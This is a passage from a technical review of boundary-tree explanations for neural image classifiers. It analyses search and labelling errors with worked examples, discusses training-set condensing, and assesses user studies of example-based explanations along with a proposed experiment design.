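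There may also be too few test images near the boundary, and generating more is risky. When Burger added random noise to census records, about 73 per cent of the new records were impossible, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) describes a more careful method for two-class classifiers. It finds the training examples of the opposite class that are nearest to the query, and searches along the line from the query to each one. Each step tests the midpoint and keeps the half in which the predicted class changes, so ten steps locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length. For images, the method searches in the compressed representation of a second network, which can turn points back into images, because distances between raw pixels mean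 little. The boundary points could serve as extra test cases for a tree, and they give a distance to the boundary that does not depend on the softmax probabilities.

### Matching answers and matching reasons

The tree and the network could agree perfectly near a query and still reach their answers in different ways. In another experiment, Burger fitted linear surrogates around 250 census records and varied how he drew the samples. Shuffling the values within feature columns changed which feature had the most weight in 16 to 20 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when he only drew a fresh sample. The surrogates' average disagreement with the classifier stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so surrogates that were about equally faithful by this measure gave different explanations.

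*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that two networks can produce the same output using different internal algorithms, so a surrogate may contain features that the original lacks. The language models that Chlenski and colleagues compared differed most in fine detail. For the median pair, one model's responses accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the other's when the researchers deleted whole sentences, and 17 per cent when they deleted single words.

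Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of fidelity scores to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The evidence above counts against half of this assumption, since models can agree for different reasons. The other half is safer, because a surrogate that reaches a different decision from the network cannot accurately describe how the network decided. Agreement is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and Chlenski and colleagues likewise call it "a useful screen".

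Checking whether a boundary tree agrees with the network on a query takes almost no extra computation, because the network has to process every query before the tree can classify it. When the two answers differ, the builder can withhold the tree's path, since that path would explain an answer the network did not give. On the MNIST test set, the builder would withhold about 28 of 10,000 paths.

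## Errors caused by the search and by the stored examples

When a boundary tree and its network disagree about an image, the cause can be the search, the stored examples, their labels or the distance measure. A builder can usually find the cause with two slower searches, one that compares the image with every stored example and one that compares it with every training example, using the network's predictions as labels. In the table, the "right" class is the one the network gives the image.

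| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The nearest stored example's label differs from the network's prediction for that example | Use the network's predictions as labels |
| Search | The nearest stored example has the right class, but the tree gives another | Compare the query with every stored example |
| Limit on children | The distance to the query increases along the path | Remove the limit |
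| Missing example | The nearest stored example has the wrong class, but the nearest training example has the right one | Store more examples, or choose them better |
| Distance | Even the nearest training example has the wrong class | Change the representation |

Two faults can cancel out, for example when the search misses a stored example of the wrong class and finds one of the right class. The checks should therefore cover all the test images, including those where the tree and the network agree.

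Published results only partly separate these sources of error. On raw MNIST pixels, Zoran and colleagues report an error of 11.01 per cent for a single tree and 5.0 per cent for a search of the whole training set. These errors are measured against the true labels, but the same reasoning applies. The distance accounts for about 5 points, and the search and the missing examples together add about 6. An exhaustive search of the 8,536 stored examples would show how much each of those two causes adds, but Zoran and colleagues do not report one.

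### When the search misses the nearest example

Mathy and colleagues describe the final node as "locally closest" to the query. None of its children is closer, but an example on another branch may be.

The tree of four points from the first section shows how this happens. Its root, (0,0), is of class A. The root's children, (4,0) and (0,3), are of class B, and (4,0) has a child of class A at (3,4). A query at (2,4) is 4.47 from both the root and (4,0), and 2.24 from (0,3), so the search moves to (0,3), which has no children, and predicts B. The nearest stored example is (3,4), at a distance of 1 and of class A, but the search never reaches it because it is below (4,0).

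This tree misclassifies one of its own examples. A query at exactly (3,4) is 5 from the root, 4.12 from (4,0) and 3.16 from (0,3), so the search again ends at (0,3) and predicts B. The search could find (3,4) when it was first added to the tree, but (0,3) was added later and diverted the search. A builder can test for this without new data by searching for each stored example and counting the searches that end at a node with a different label.

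Comparing the query with every stored example fixes both mistakes. The MNIST EB-tree has 102 nodes with ten probabilities each, so this takes only 1,020 squared differences per query.

However, switching to an exhaustive search after the tree is finished can introduce new errors. Suppose a fifth training example arrives at (2,4) with class B. The tree already predicts B there, so the algorithm discards the example. An exhaustive search of the four stored examples would predict A for that point. To avoid this, the builder can use the exhaustive search during training too, and attach each new example to its nearest stored example if their labels differ. Every edge still joins examples of different classes, and the fifth example enters the tree as a child of (3,4).

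An exhaustive search gives the user a nearest example but no path. The builder can still show the chain of edges from the root to that example. For the query at (2,4) and the original four points, the chain is (0,0), (4,0), (3,4), at distances of 4.47, 4.47 and 1 from the query. The builder should explain that this chain shows only where the example is in the tree, because the search would not have followed it based on the query's distances.

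### Two effects of order

If the same four points arrive in the order (0,0), (0,3), (3,4), (4,0), the tree classifies the query correctly. (0,3) is already in the tree when (3,4) arrives, so (3,4) becomes its child. The search for the query at (2,4) moves to (0,3), then to (3,4), and the tree predicts A. Both trees store the same four points and differ only in their edges, so an exhaustive search would give the same answer for both.

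Order can also change which examples the tree stores. The four points can arrive in 24 orders, and the tree predicts A for this query in 21 of them. The original order is one of the three exceptions. In the other two, (3,4) arrives second, after (0,0). Both points are labelled A, so the algorithm discards (3,4). The nearest remaining example is (0,3), so even an exhaustive search of the stored examples predicts B.

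Growing several trees from the same data in different random orders can separate errors caused by the search from errors caused by the stored examples. If the trees disagree about a query but exhaustive searches of their stored examples agree, the disagreement comes from the trees' edges. If the exhaustive searches also disagree, the trees have stored different examples, and a better search will not resolve the disagreement.

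Search errors also make trees larger. Suppose the next training example for the original tree is an A at (2.9,4), only 0.1 from the stored A at (3,4). The search ends at (0,3) and predicts B, so the algorithm stores the new example even though it nearly duplicates a stored one. The extra node corrects later answers in that area.

### The limit on children

Mathy and colleagues limited each node to 50 children in their classification tests. The search cannot stop at a node that has reached this limit, even if the node is closer to the query than all its children, because a training search that stopped there might need to give the node another child.

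Mathy and colleagues explain why the limit makes large trees faster by using an idealised dataset in which all the examples are equally far apart and the tree keeps every one. The root then needs about q²/2 examples to gain q children, so after N examples it has about √(2N). For 60,000 examples that is about 346 children, and every search measures the distance to all of them. With a limit of 50 children, the root is full after about 1,250 examples, and search time then grows only logarithmically with N.

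The drawback of limiting the number of children per node is that no search can end at a full node. If the limit is 2, the root of the original four-point tree is full. A query at (1,0) is 1 from the root, 3 from (4,0) and 3.16 from (0,3). The search has to leave the root, so it moves to (4,0) and predicts B instead of A. Even a query at the root's own position, (0,0), gets the wrong class, because the search moves to (0,3).

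Without a limit, every move takes the search closer to the query, so any rise in distance along a path, here from 1 to 3, must be caused by the limit. Such a path also makes a poor explanation, because the user sees a good match followed by a worse one.

Limiting the number of children per node saves almost no time in a tree of about a hundred examples, so the builder can leave the limit out. In softmax space, a low limit could cause serious errors. The flat tree that copies a ten-class network has nine children at its root, so with a limit of 9 the tree could never predict the root's class.

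### One tree or fifty

On raw MNIST pixels, Mathy and colleagues' forest of fifty trees had an error of 2.24 per cent, about a fifth of the single tree's 11.01 per cent. The two tests are not directly comparable, because exhaustive search had an error of 3.08 per cent in the forest's test and 5.0 per cent in the single tree's. If the single tree's error differed between the tests in the same proportion, it would have been about 6.8 per cent in the forest's test (11.01 × 3.08/5.0), still about three times the forest's error.

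A forest helps because trees with different roots tend to make different search errors. Each tree votes for the label of its final node, and the vote's weight is 1 divided by that node's distance from the query. A search that goes wrong usually ends far from the query, so its vote counts for less. For the query at (2,4), the original four-point tree votes for B with a weight of 1/2.24, or 0.45, and the reordered tree votes for A with a weight of 1. Together they predict A, with 69 per cent of the vote.

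Different roots seem to be enough for this. When Mathy and colleagues also reshuffled the rest of the data for each tree, the MNIST error was slightly higher, at 2.6 per cent.

Showing only the path whose final node is closest to the query, instead of all fifty paths, can produce an explanation that contradicts the forest's prediction. That path's tree has the largest weight, but the other trees can outvote it. For example, if one tree ends at an A at distance 1 and three trees end at Bs at distance 2.24, the forest predicts B by 1.34 to 1, but the displayed path ends at an A. With about a hundred stored examples, an exhaustive search of one tree is a better choice because it removes the search errors and leaves one set of examples to inspect, though it cannot correct errors caused by examples that the tree never stored.

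### How few examples are enough

Researchers have studied the choice of stored examples since long before boundary trees, as the problem of condensing a training set. The aim is usually a small consistent subset, one that gets every training example right. *Reducing Nearest Neighbor Training Sets Optimally and Exactly* (2023) notes that finding the smallest one is NP-hard even with two classes. Guaranteeing a result close to the smallest is hard too, according to Flores-Velazco (2020), in *Social Distancing is Good for Points too!*

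Practical methods therefore use rules of thumb, starting with Hart's rule of 1968. *Weighted Distance Nearest Neighbor Condensing* (2023) notes that no method had a concrete limit on the size of its result until Gottlieb and colleagues introduced NET about half a century later. NET finds the smallest distance between any two examples of different classes, then stores enough examples that every training example lies within that distance of a stored one. The stored set is consistent but can be very large. On one two-class dataset in the plane, Flores-Velazco and Mount found that NET kept over 90 per cent of the points, while other methods kept 3 per cent.

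One of their constructions shows why the number of dimensions matters. It places a single red example at the centre of a sphere of radius 1 and covers the surface with blue examples. A stored blue example gives the right class only to blue examples that are closer to it than to the centre, and these form a cap around it. In three dimensions the cap has a quarter of the sphere's area, so a consistent subset needs at least four blue examples. In ten dimensions the cap has only about 6 per cent of the area, so the subset needs at least 18. This minimum grows exponentially with the dimension, whichever method selects the subset.

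Real data are rarely this awkward, and a builder can check in advance by finding each training example's nearest example of a different class and counting the distinct examples found. This count, κ, appears in several of the proven size limits. Flores-Velazco lists κ for 29 training sets, where it ranges from under 1 per cent of the examples to 69 per cent. In one series of artificial sets with 100,000 points and three classes, κ rises from 1,909 in two dimensions to 22,255 in five.

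Angiulli's order-independent method adds a batch of misclassified examples in each round, and examples in the same batch can be almost identical. Flores-Velazco constructed a dataset on which the method stores far more examples than it needs. Adding one example at a time gives a proven limit on the number stored, but the two versions performed about equally well on the 29 training sets.

A boundary tree also adds one example at a time, but this proof does not apply to it. The proof relies on the algorithm discarding any new example that is closer to a stored example of its own class than to any example of another class. An exact search ensures this because it classifies such an example correctly. The tree's greedy search can miss the stored example, as it did with the near-duplicate at (2.9,4).

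Keeping all the border points guarantees the same answer as the full training set for every possible query, not only for the training examples. A training example is a border point if the region of queries closest to it touches the region of an example from another class. Finding these points is practical in two dimensions, but the computation required grows quickly in higher dimensions. Flores-Velazco and Mount later designed a data structure that is guaranteed to return the class of an approximate nearest neighbour for every query, and whose size depends on the border points instead of the whole training set. But where only one class is possible, it stores just the class, so a user with an easy query would get an answer but no example to look at.

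### Why examples near the boundary are often odd

Most members of a class resemble one another, so examples near the boundary are usually unlike the rest of their class. Schneider and Casanova (2025) report in *Improving classifier decision boundaries and interpretability using nearest neighbors* that network boundaries typically lie where training data are sparse, which makes the boundaries highly sensitive to a few examples.

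*Improving classifier decision boundaries using nearest neighbors* (Schneider, 2023), an earlier version of this work, describes a test on three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each test image, Schneider found the three nearest training images in the network's representation. He recorded how many shared the test image's class, a measure he calls pureness, and their average distance from the test image. He also blended the network's output for each test image with its outputs for the neighbours to test whether this improved accuracy.

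| Network | Correlation of pureness with distance | Mean distance, correctly classified images | Mean distance, misclassified images | Accuracy gain from blending (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | −0.35 | 3.985 | 4.099 | 0.05 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | −0.49 | 1.434 | 1.565 | 0.09 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | −0.29 | 3.588 | 3.614 | 0.10 |

Images with distant neighbours tend to have neighbours from other classes, but the tendency is modest. The squared correlations show that distance accounts for 8 to 24 per cent of the variation in pureness. Misclassified images are only 1 to 9 per cent farther from their neighbours than correctly classified ones, so distance alone is a poor predictor of errors.

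Schneider concludes that sparse data lead networks to overfit their boundaries. The tiny gains from blending suggest that this overfitting barely reduces the accuracy of large networks, or that using neighbours corrects little of it. Blending improved smaller networks that he trained himself by up to 3.1 points. The 2023 experiments did not remove individual training examples to measure how far the boundary moves, so they give only indirect evidence that the boundary depends on a few examples. If it does, retraining a network on slightly different data could move the boundary and make the tree's stored examples out of date.

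Wrong labels are another source of odd examples. The label of a mislabelled ordinary picture usually differs from the tree's prediction, so the algorithm stores the picture. Suppose a two-class tree in softmax space has a root to which the network gives a class 1 probability of 0.90. The next example has a class 1 probability of 0.80 but is mislabelled as class 2. The tree stores it and then predicts class 2 for every query with a class 1 probability below 0.85, although the network predicts class 1 down to 0.50. If a correctly labelled example then arrives at 0.81, the tree stores that too, but it still wrongly predicts class 2 for queries between 0.50 and 0.805.

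Label errors can therefore take up a large part of a small tree. If 0.1 per cent of the 60,000 MNIST training images had wrong labels and the tree stored them all, they would take up 60 nodes. Using the network's predictions as labels prevents this wherever the network has not learned the wrong label. In the example, the picture at 0.80 would get the label 1 and the algorithm would discard it.

Relabelling does not help with pictures that are truly ambiguous. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, studied how such pictures affect other kinds of explanation. They define class outliers as training examples with a high loss, meaning those that are hard for the network to classify. They used photographs of dogs and fish, and text messages labelled as spam or not, to test four methods that estimate how much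 each training example influenced a prediction. For three of the methods, the photographs that appeared most often as explanations were class outliers, which tended to be irrelevant to the image being explained.

The fourth method, relative influence, is designed to suppress examples that affect many predictions. With two examples per explanation, it scored 0.74 for relevance, the average similarity between the query and its explanation, while ordinary influence functions scored 0.50. Its explanations also used 37 per cent of the training examples, compared with 9.5 per cent for ordinary influence functions.

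However, suppressing the outliers also hid rules that the classifier had learned. Nematov and colleagues planted rules in the text messages, such as labelling every message in French as spam, and checked that the classifier had learned them. The share of examples offered as explanations that involved the relevant rule was 0.76 for influence functions and 0.20 for relative influence. Examples that follow or break an unusual rule tend to have a high loss, so relative influence removed the examples that would have revealed the rule. The relevance scores come from the photographs and the rule scores from the messages, so the study does not measure both effects on the same data. The results still give a builder good reason to correct wrong labels but keep ambiguous examples, which can help to explain equally ambiguous queries.

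A boundary tree chooses its examples by distance, not influence, so these scores do not apply to it directly. But it repeats its examples far more. The EB-tree for MNIST can show only 0.17 per cent of the training images, and every path starts at the same root. Nematov and colleagues measure repetition by dividing the number of examples that two explanations share by the total number of distinct examples across the two. Two paths of four examples that share only the root score 1/7, or 0.14, the same as the average for influence functions with two examples per explanation.

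The choice of root therefore needs particular care. Wu and colleagues start with the training example closest to the boundary, so every explanation begins with one of the most ambiguous images in the dataset. Starting with a typical example would give users a clearer first image but make the edges just below the root longer.

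## Reading the path and testing it on people

When the search moves from a parent to one of its children, the query is closer to that child than to the parent or any of the parent's other children, in the space the builder chose. When the search stops, the query is closer to the final node than to any of its children. The path establishes only these comparisons, so a closer example may lie on another branch.

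In the tree of four points, the search for the query at (4,3) goes from the root, (0,0), to (4,0) and then to (3,4). The path A, B, A means the query is closer to (4,0) than to (0,0) or (0,3), and closer to (3,4) than to (4,0).

If the builder measures distances between softmax outputs, as Wu and colleagues did, "closer" means only that the network gives the two pictures more similar probabilities. The pictures may also look alike, but the search doesn't compare their appearance. A user who sees a query beside a stored frog and concludes that the network noticed green skin is making an inference that the match itself doesn't support.

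Every edge joins nodes of different classes, so the label changes at each step. A path might run aeroplane, bird, aeroplane, bird. The network finishes its computation before the search begins, so these changes don't show it switching between answers, though a user could read them that way. The last two nodes are the most useful part of the path because they form a contrast, such as "bird, not aeroplane". The final node's children, if it has any, provide further contrasts.

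### Two checks on a path

The contrast may not involve the network's second most probable class. Suppose a three-class network gives a query the probabilities (0.55, 0.10, 0.35), so it predicts class 1 and ranks class 3 second. The search has reached a class 2 example at (0.40, 0.55, 0.05), whose only child is a class 1 example at (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). The query is 0.56 from the parent and 0.19 from the child, so the search moves to the child and gives the same answer as the network. The user sees "class 1, not class 2", although the network gave class 3 a much higher probability than class 2.

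To check for this, the builder can compare the parent's label with the network's runner-up class for each test image and report how often they match. With ten classes, a label picked at random from the other nine would match 11 per cent of the time. An EB-tree should do much better, because boundary stitching searches for partners in each stored example's runner-up class, but Wu and colleagues do not report the match rate. When the parent's label differs from the runner-up class, the builder can show the nearest stored example of the runner-up class instead of the parent. This also works when the search stops at the root, leaving only one picture in the path.

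The second check is to compare the query with every stored example. If the nearest one is the final node, the builder could remove all the earlier pictures without changing the prediction. For the query at (4,3), the nearest of the four points is (3,4), which is also where the search ended. If the nearest example is a different one, the greedy search missed it. The route provides no extra evidence for the label in either case. Even when Zoran and colleagues trained a network through the tree, the moves before the last one cancelled out of the loss. The earlier pictures are therefore worth showing only if they help the user, and experiments with people are needed to find that out.

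### Three mistakes on CIFAR-10

Wu and colleagues use their CIFAR-10 tree to discuss three test images that the network misclassified.

| Test image | Network's answer | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Bird | Its tail resembles that of a long-tailed bird at the end of the path; the training data lack similar aeroplanes |
| Deer | Dog | Partial views of an object often lead to errors |
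| Green aeroplane | Frog | Its colour and shape resemble those of the frog on the path; the training data lack similar aeroplanes |

In each case the network had already given the wrong class the highest probability. A tree that agrees with the network must end at an example of that class, so the first path had to end at a bird. The path adds information by showing which bird. The tree stores 119 images from ten classes, about 12 per class, so the bird with the most similar softmax output could have a long tail by coincidence.

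The resemblances still suggest useful experiments. As well as painting out the first aeroplane's tail, someone could recolour the green aeroplane grey and crop other pictures of deer to show only part of the animal. If the network still classifies the grey aeroplane as a frog, the green colour alone did not cause the mistake.

The claim about missing training data is stronger, and no path can establish it. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of each class, so a kind of aeroplane absent from the tree may still be common in the training set. Wu and colleagues say the training set lacks similar aeroplanes, but they don't say how they searched or how similar an aeroplane had to be. Even if green aeroplanes are rare, their rarity may not have caused the error, since networks classify many unusual pictures correctly.

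The claim implies that the network would have been right if it had seen more such aeroplanes. The way to test this is to change the data and retrain. For the green aeroplane, a researcher could train 20 networks, each from different random starting weights, on each of these training sets:

1. the original data
2. the original data plus 100 green aeroplanes
3. the original data plus 100 ordinary aeroplanes
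4. the original data without the frogs closest to the misclassified image in the network's representation

The researcher would then count how many networks in each group make the mistake, on this image and on other green aeroplanes kept out of training. If the mistake persists in groups 1 and 3 but mostly disappears in group 2, the missing-data explanation is probably right. If group 3 improves as much as group 2, the original training set had too few aeroplanes of any kind. If group 4 improves, the frogs contributed to the mistake. The first group is needed because, as Jiang and colleagues found, two networks can classify many images differently even when only the randomness in training differs. If half the networks in that group get the image right, the original mistake was largely due to chance.

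### Paths or pairs

In the abstract of their 2017 paper, Wu and colleagues say that "traversing data points in the tree" gives users a significantly better understanding of the network. The abstract of the 2018 conference version, *Sharing Deep Neural Network Models with Interpretation*, is nearly identical but attributes this to "data point pairs in the tree". The difference matters to anyone building an explanation tool, because a pair is a single edge, which anyone can inspect without a query or a search.

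The 2017 paper has some evidence that pairs help people understand a network. Wu and colleagues collected all the edges between two classes and showed the pairs side by side to ten people. From the pairs of 2s and 7s, participants noticed that a digit needed a long horizontal line at the bottom for the network to classify it as a 2. Nine of the ten believed they now understood how the network made the decision. The researchers then chose four test digits to check the rule, and the network's classifications matched it every time. Someone guessing between 2 and 7 would get all four right one time in 16. Participants also concluded that the network tends to mistake birds with raised wings for aeroplanes, and it did so for both birds the researchers tried.

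These checks are better evidence than the participants' belief that they understood, because the rules could have failed. But the researchers chose the test images, and the digit rule is close to how anyone would tell a 2 from a 7, so the output of a network that classifies 99.44 per cent of digits correctly will usually match it. The bird rule is more informative because it predicts mistakes. A proper test would check whether the network has a higher error rate on all the test birds with raised wings than on the other test birds.

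Hüllermeier gives a reason to expect pairs to help. Suppose the manager of a journal rated B asks why it did not get an A. If the answer only points to a similar journal rated B, the manager can ask how similar is similar enough. A more convincing answer would add a pair of journals that differ in the same way, one rated A and the other B. If they differ mainly by 100 articles a year, the manager can see that 100 articles may be decisive. An edge of a boundary tree is also such a pair, but photographs are harder to compare than journals. The journals in Hüllermeier's data have five named features, while two photographs differ in thousands of pixels and the user has to guess which differences matter.

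### The pilot study

The evidence for paths comes from a pilot study by Wu and colleagues with ten people who had no experience of machine learning. For each of 100 test images per dataset, ten from each class, participants saw ten paths: the tree's own path, two slightly modified versions of it, and seven random walks down the tree from the root. Asked to choose the path that gave them the most insight into the network's decision, they chose the tree's own path 97 per cent of the time for MNIST and 96 per cent for CIFAR-10, with standard deviations of 2 and 3 percentage points.

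Random choice would give 10 per cent, but the task is easier than choosing among ten equally plausible paths. A random walk will often end at a picture of the wrong class, so a participant who looks for a path ending in a similar picture can quickly dismiss most of the seven random walks, leaving mainly the tree's path and the two modified ones. Wu and colleagues do not say what they modified, but if they changed the final picture, participants could find the right path just by matching pictures, without knowing anything about the network.

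The study therefore measures plausibility, or how convincing a path looks. Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its answers to new pictures, including its mistakes, but participants were not asked to do this. They also didn't compare a path with a simpler display, such as the final picture alone.

Plausible paths are most likely to do harm when the network is wrong. At its usual error rate, the CIFAR-10 network would misclassify about seven of the 100 images, and the average participant rejected the tree's path on four. Wu and colleagues do not report results separately for the misclassified images, so it is unclear how often participants noticed when something was wrong. All four rejections could have been for misclassified images, or none could, in which case participants found the paths for the network's mistakes as convincing as the rest.

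### Predicting the network's answers

In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) ran the kind of study that the EB-tree needs. They asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label a picture as being about baseball, and revealed the classifier's answer after each prediction. Everyone started with a set of 20 pictures. In the next two sets of 20, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours, on a two-dimensional map made from a network's representations.

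In the last set, people who saw neighbours predicted 14.3 of the classifier's 20 answers correctly on average, while the control group, who saw none, predicted 12.8. However, the researchers had chosen the pictures so that the classifier was right on exactly 14 in each set. The control group labelled about 98 per cent of the pictures correctly, so they could have scored about 14 by assuming that the classifier was always right. People who saw neighbours did only slightly better than that.

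Neighbours tended to improve people's predictions when most of them belonged to the class that the classifier chose, and to make predictions worse when few did. A boundary tree would have an unfair advantage in such a test, because the final node's label is the correct answer whenever the tree agrees with the network. Participants should instead study paths first, then predict the network's answers for new pictures without seeing their paths.

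The neighbours also affected how people labelled the pictures. Participants' own labels were 98.9 per cent correct before they saw any neighbours, but 92.4 and 93.4 per cent correct in the two sets with neighbours. In the control group, 99 per cent labelled one picture correctly, but 44 per cent of those who saw its neighbours labelled it incorrectly.

### Catching wrong predictions

People who rely on a network's answers need to know when to reject one. Nearest-neighbour explanations often make this harder because they usually show only examples from the predicted class. When the prediction is wrong, the user sees the pictures from the wrong class that are closest to the query in the network's representation, which are the ones most likely to make the mistake look reasonable.

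In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) ran user studies with MNIST digits, using neighbours found by giving more weight to the features that mattered more to the network. People who saw these neighbours judged the network's mistakes to be "less incorrect" than did people who had not seen them. According to a summary in *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), the neighbours did not change people's view of correct answers or increase trust in the system. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments with 349 people in which examples also made mistakes seem more correct.

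Almost anyone can recognise a digit, so these participants could judge the answers for themselves, but bird species are harder to recognise. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation, including a tree called ProtoTree, on 950 people. ProtoTree stores a small patch of a training image at each node and chooses a branch according to whether the new picture contains something similar. The full tree, with 511 decision nodes and up to ten steps, overwhelmed people in early trials, so the researchers simplified it.

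Participants believed 66.0 per cent of ProtoTree's correct predictions and 62.8 per cent of its wrong ones. In another version of the task, they looked for the first step on the path they disagreed with, but still told right predictions from wrong ones no better than chance. They understood how a decision tree works, answering 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple one correctly. Their difficulty more likely arose because ProtoTree's similarity ratings differed from people's, with a correlation of only 0.06.

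*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues asked people to rate vague concepts on a fine-grained scale, which tends to give unreliable ratings, and did not show the pictures the way the models use them. The first objection weakens the evidence about similarity more than the finding that people believed wrong predictions, while the second could apply to both.

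A boundary tree shows pictures from several classes, which may be an advantage. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing five examples for a predicted bird species. One group of 33 people saw the five nearest training pictures from the predicted species. Another group of 27 saw the nearest picture from each of the five most probable species. The table compares these results with those for ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet, which matches parts of a picture to stored patches for each class.

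| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted (%) | Wrong predictions accepted (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| Five examples, predicted species only | 91.0 | 77.7 | 13.3 |
| Five examples, five most probable species | 79.8 | 50.7 | 29.1 |

The difference would be zero if people could not tell right predictions from wrong ones. Showing other likely species raised the difference from 13 to 29 points. The first two rows come from a different experiment, in which participants did not see the names of the species, so they are not directly comparable with the last two.

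However, people who saw five species also rejected more correct predictions. The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, but their classifier was right 88.59 per cent of the time on the full test set. At that rate, people who saw five species would make the right decision 0.886 × 79.8 + 0.114 × 49.3 ≈ 76 per cent of the time, and people who saw one species about 83 per cent. Someone who accepted every prediction would be right 89 per cent of the time.

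The five-species display gains 27.0 points on wrong predictions and loses 11.2 points on correct ones. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, it is the better choice only when the classifier is wrong more than 29 per cent of the time (11.2/(11.2 + 27.0)). With this classifier, it is the better choice only if accepting a wrong prediction is at least 3.2 times as bad as rejecting a right one, which could easily be true in medicine but probably not in birdwatching.

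Nguyen and colleagues took their contrasting examples from the classes the network ranked most likely. The contrasts on a boundary tree's path depend instead on the route the search took, so a builder who hopes for the same benefit should use the runner-up check.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Examples from the predicted class alone can still help people who know the subject. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to accept or reject a network's answers. Before each question, everyone saw three random training pictures of the predicted class that the network had classified correctly and confidently. With the question, everyone saw the network's confidence, and one group also saw the three training pictures of that class nearest to the query.

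On ImageNet, which contains many everyday objects, people who saw the nearest pictures were right 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for those who saw only the confidence. On dog breeds, the people who saw the pictures did worse than the other group, at 57.2 per cent compared with 61.7 per cent. Two thirds of the images had wrong answers, including a third that the researchers altered slightly to fool the network. Someone who rejected every answer would therefore have scored about 67 per cent, better than either group did on dog breeds.

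The harm occurred mostly on the altered dog pictures, where the neighbours often came from a breed almost identical to the true one. On unaltered dog pictures, people shown the neighbours scored 82.9 per cent once the results were weighted to match the usual mix of easy and hard cases. A fixed rule that accepted answers whenever the network's confidence was high enough scored slightly lower, at 81.1 per cent.

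People who do not know the subject may do better with typical examples. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, showed 98 people a network's answers for handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Half of the 36 answers were wrong. One group saw the three nearest training examples from the predicted class, while the other saw three that were close to that class's median image in the regions that best identify the class.

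| Measure | Nearest examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness of wrong answers (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rated correctness of right answers (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Judged correctly (%) | 65 | 70 |
| Average time per answer (seconds) | 15.7 | 12.9 |

Typical examples helped people spot mistakes without making them doubt correct answers. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the examples or how much they trusted the system. Asking participants which examples gave them more insight, as the EB-tree study did with paths, could have missed the improvement.

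Ford and Keane's formula for ranking the typical examples compares each candidate with the median image but does not include the query. Taken literally, it would select the same three examples for every image that the network classifies as a 4. Every group saw examples, so the study cannot show whether typical examples are better than none. But the study does cast doubt on the design of the EB-tree, which favours the least typical members of each class.

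In at least one experiment, people made better decisions when they were shown examples than when they were given no explanation. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes this 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which people classified census records and short biographies. Some worked alone, some saw a model's predictions with the important features highlighted, and some saw its predictions with similar examples. Only the examples improved overall performance. Some of the gain may have come from the predictions, which the people working alone did not see, but the group with highlighted features saw them too and did not improve.

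### Designing a better test

None of these larger studies used a boundary tree. A useful experiment would compare five displays for the same predictions:

- no examples
- the nearest stored example
- the last two pictures on the path
- the whole path
- the nearest stored example from each of the network's two most probable classes

Participants would accept or reject each of the network's predictions. About half of the predictions should be wrong, and the researchers should report results separately for right and wrong ones, so that readers can adjust the results to their own network's error rate. Later, participants would predict the network's answers to new pictures without seeing any examples. If participants do no better with the whole path than with only its last two pictures, the builder can leave out the earlier pictures.

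Ten participants would be far too few. In Kim and colleagues' study, the standard deviation between people in accuracy on wrong predictions was about 30 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two displays at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 10² ≈ 141 people

Five displays would therefore need about 700 people. Language models might offer a cheaper first test. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley gave adapted versions of five human studies to 14 models that can read images and text, and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. On the census task, all 14 rankings correlated positively with the human one, but only four matched it exactly. The models were most reliable when the explanations were of very different kinds and had large effects on people. A path and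 its last two pictures are very similar displays, so researchers would still need to test that comparison on people.

The experiment should also compare participants with an automatic alarm that flags every image on which the tree and the network disagree. On MNIST there are about 28 such images, if the published fidelity is the share of images on which the two agree. The error rates of the tree and the network imply that only the tree is wrong on between 3 and 15 of them, so the network is wrong on the other 13 to 25. The alarm would flag between 23 and 45 per cent of the network's 56 mistakes, with at most 15 false alarms in 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10 it would flag only 2 to 4 per cent of the 710 mistakes, because the tree reproduces nearly all of them.

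## Finding mislabelled data, detecting new classes and sharing models

Wu and colleagues propose three uses for an EB-tree besides explaining single predictions: finding wrong labels in the training data, detecting inputs from classes the network was not trained on, and sharing a network without sharing its training set. They tested the first two only on MNIST. They designed the tree for the third use.

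### Listing the pairs along a boundary

The search for wrong labels starts with boundary projection, which collects every edge in the tree that joins an example of one chosen class to an example of another. This operation produced the pairs of 2s and 7s that the ten participants studied.

The lists are short. A tree with 102 nodes has 101 edges, and ten classes form 45 pairs, so the average pair has just over two edges. Boundary stitching creates more edges between classes that the network confuses, so the pair 3 and 5 has more than average, while 0 and 1 may have none.

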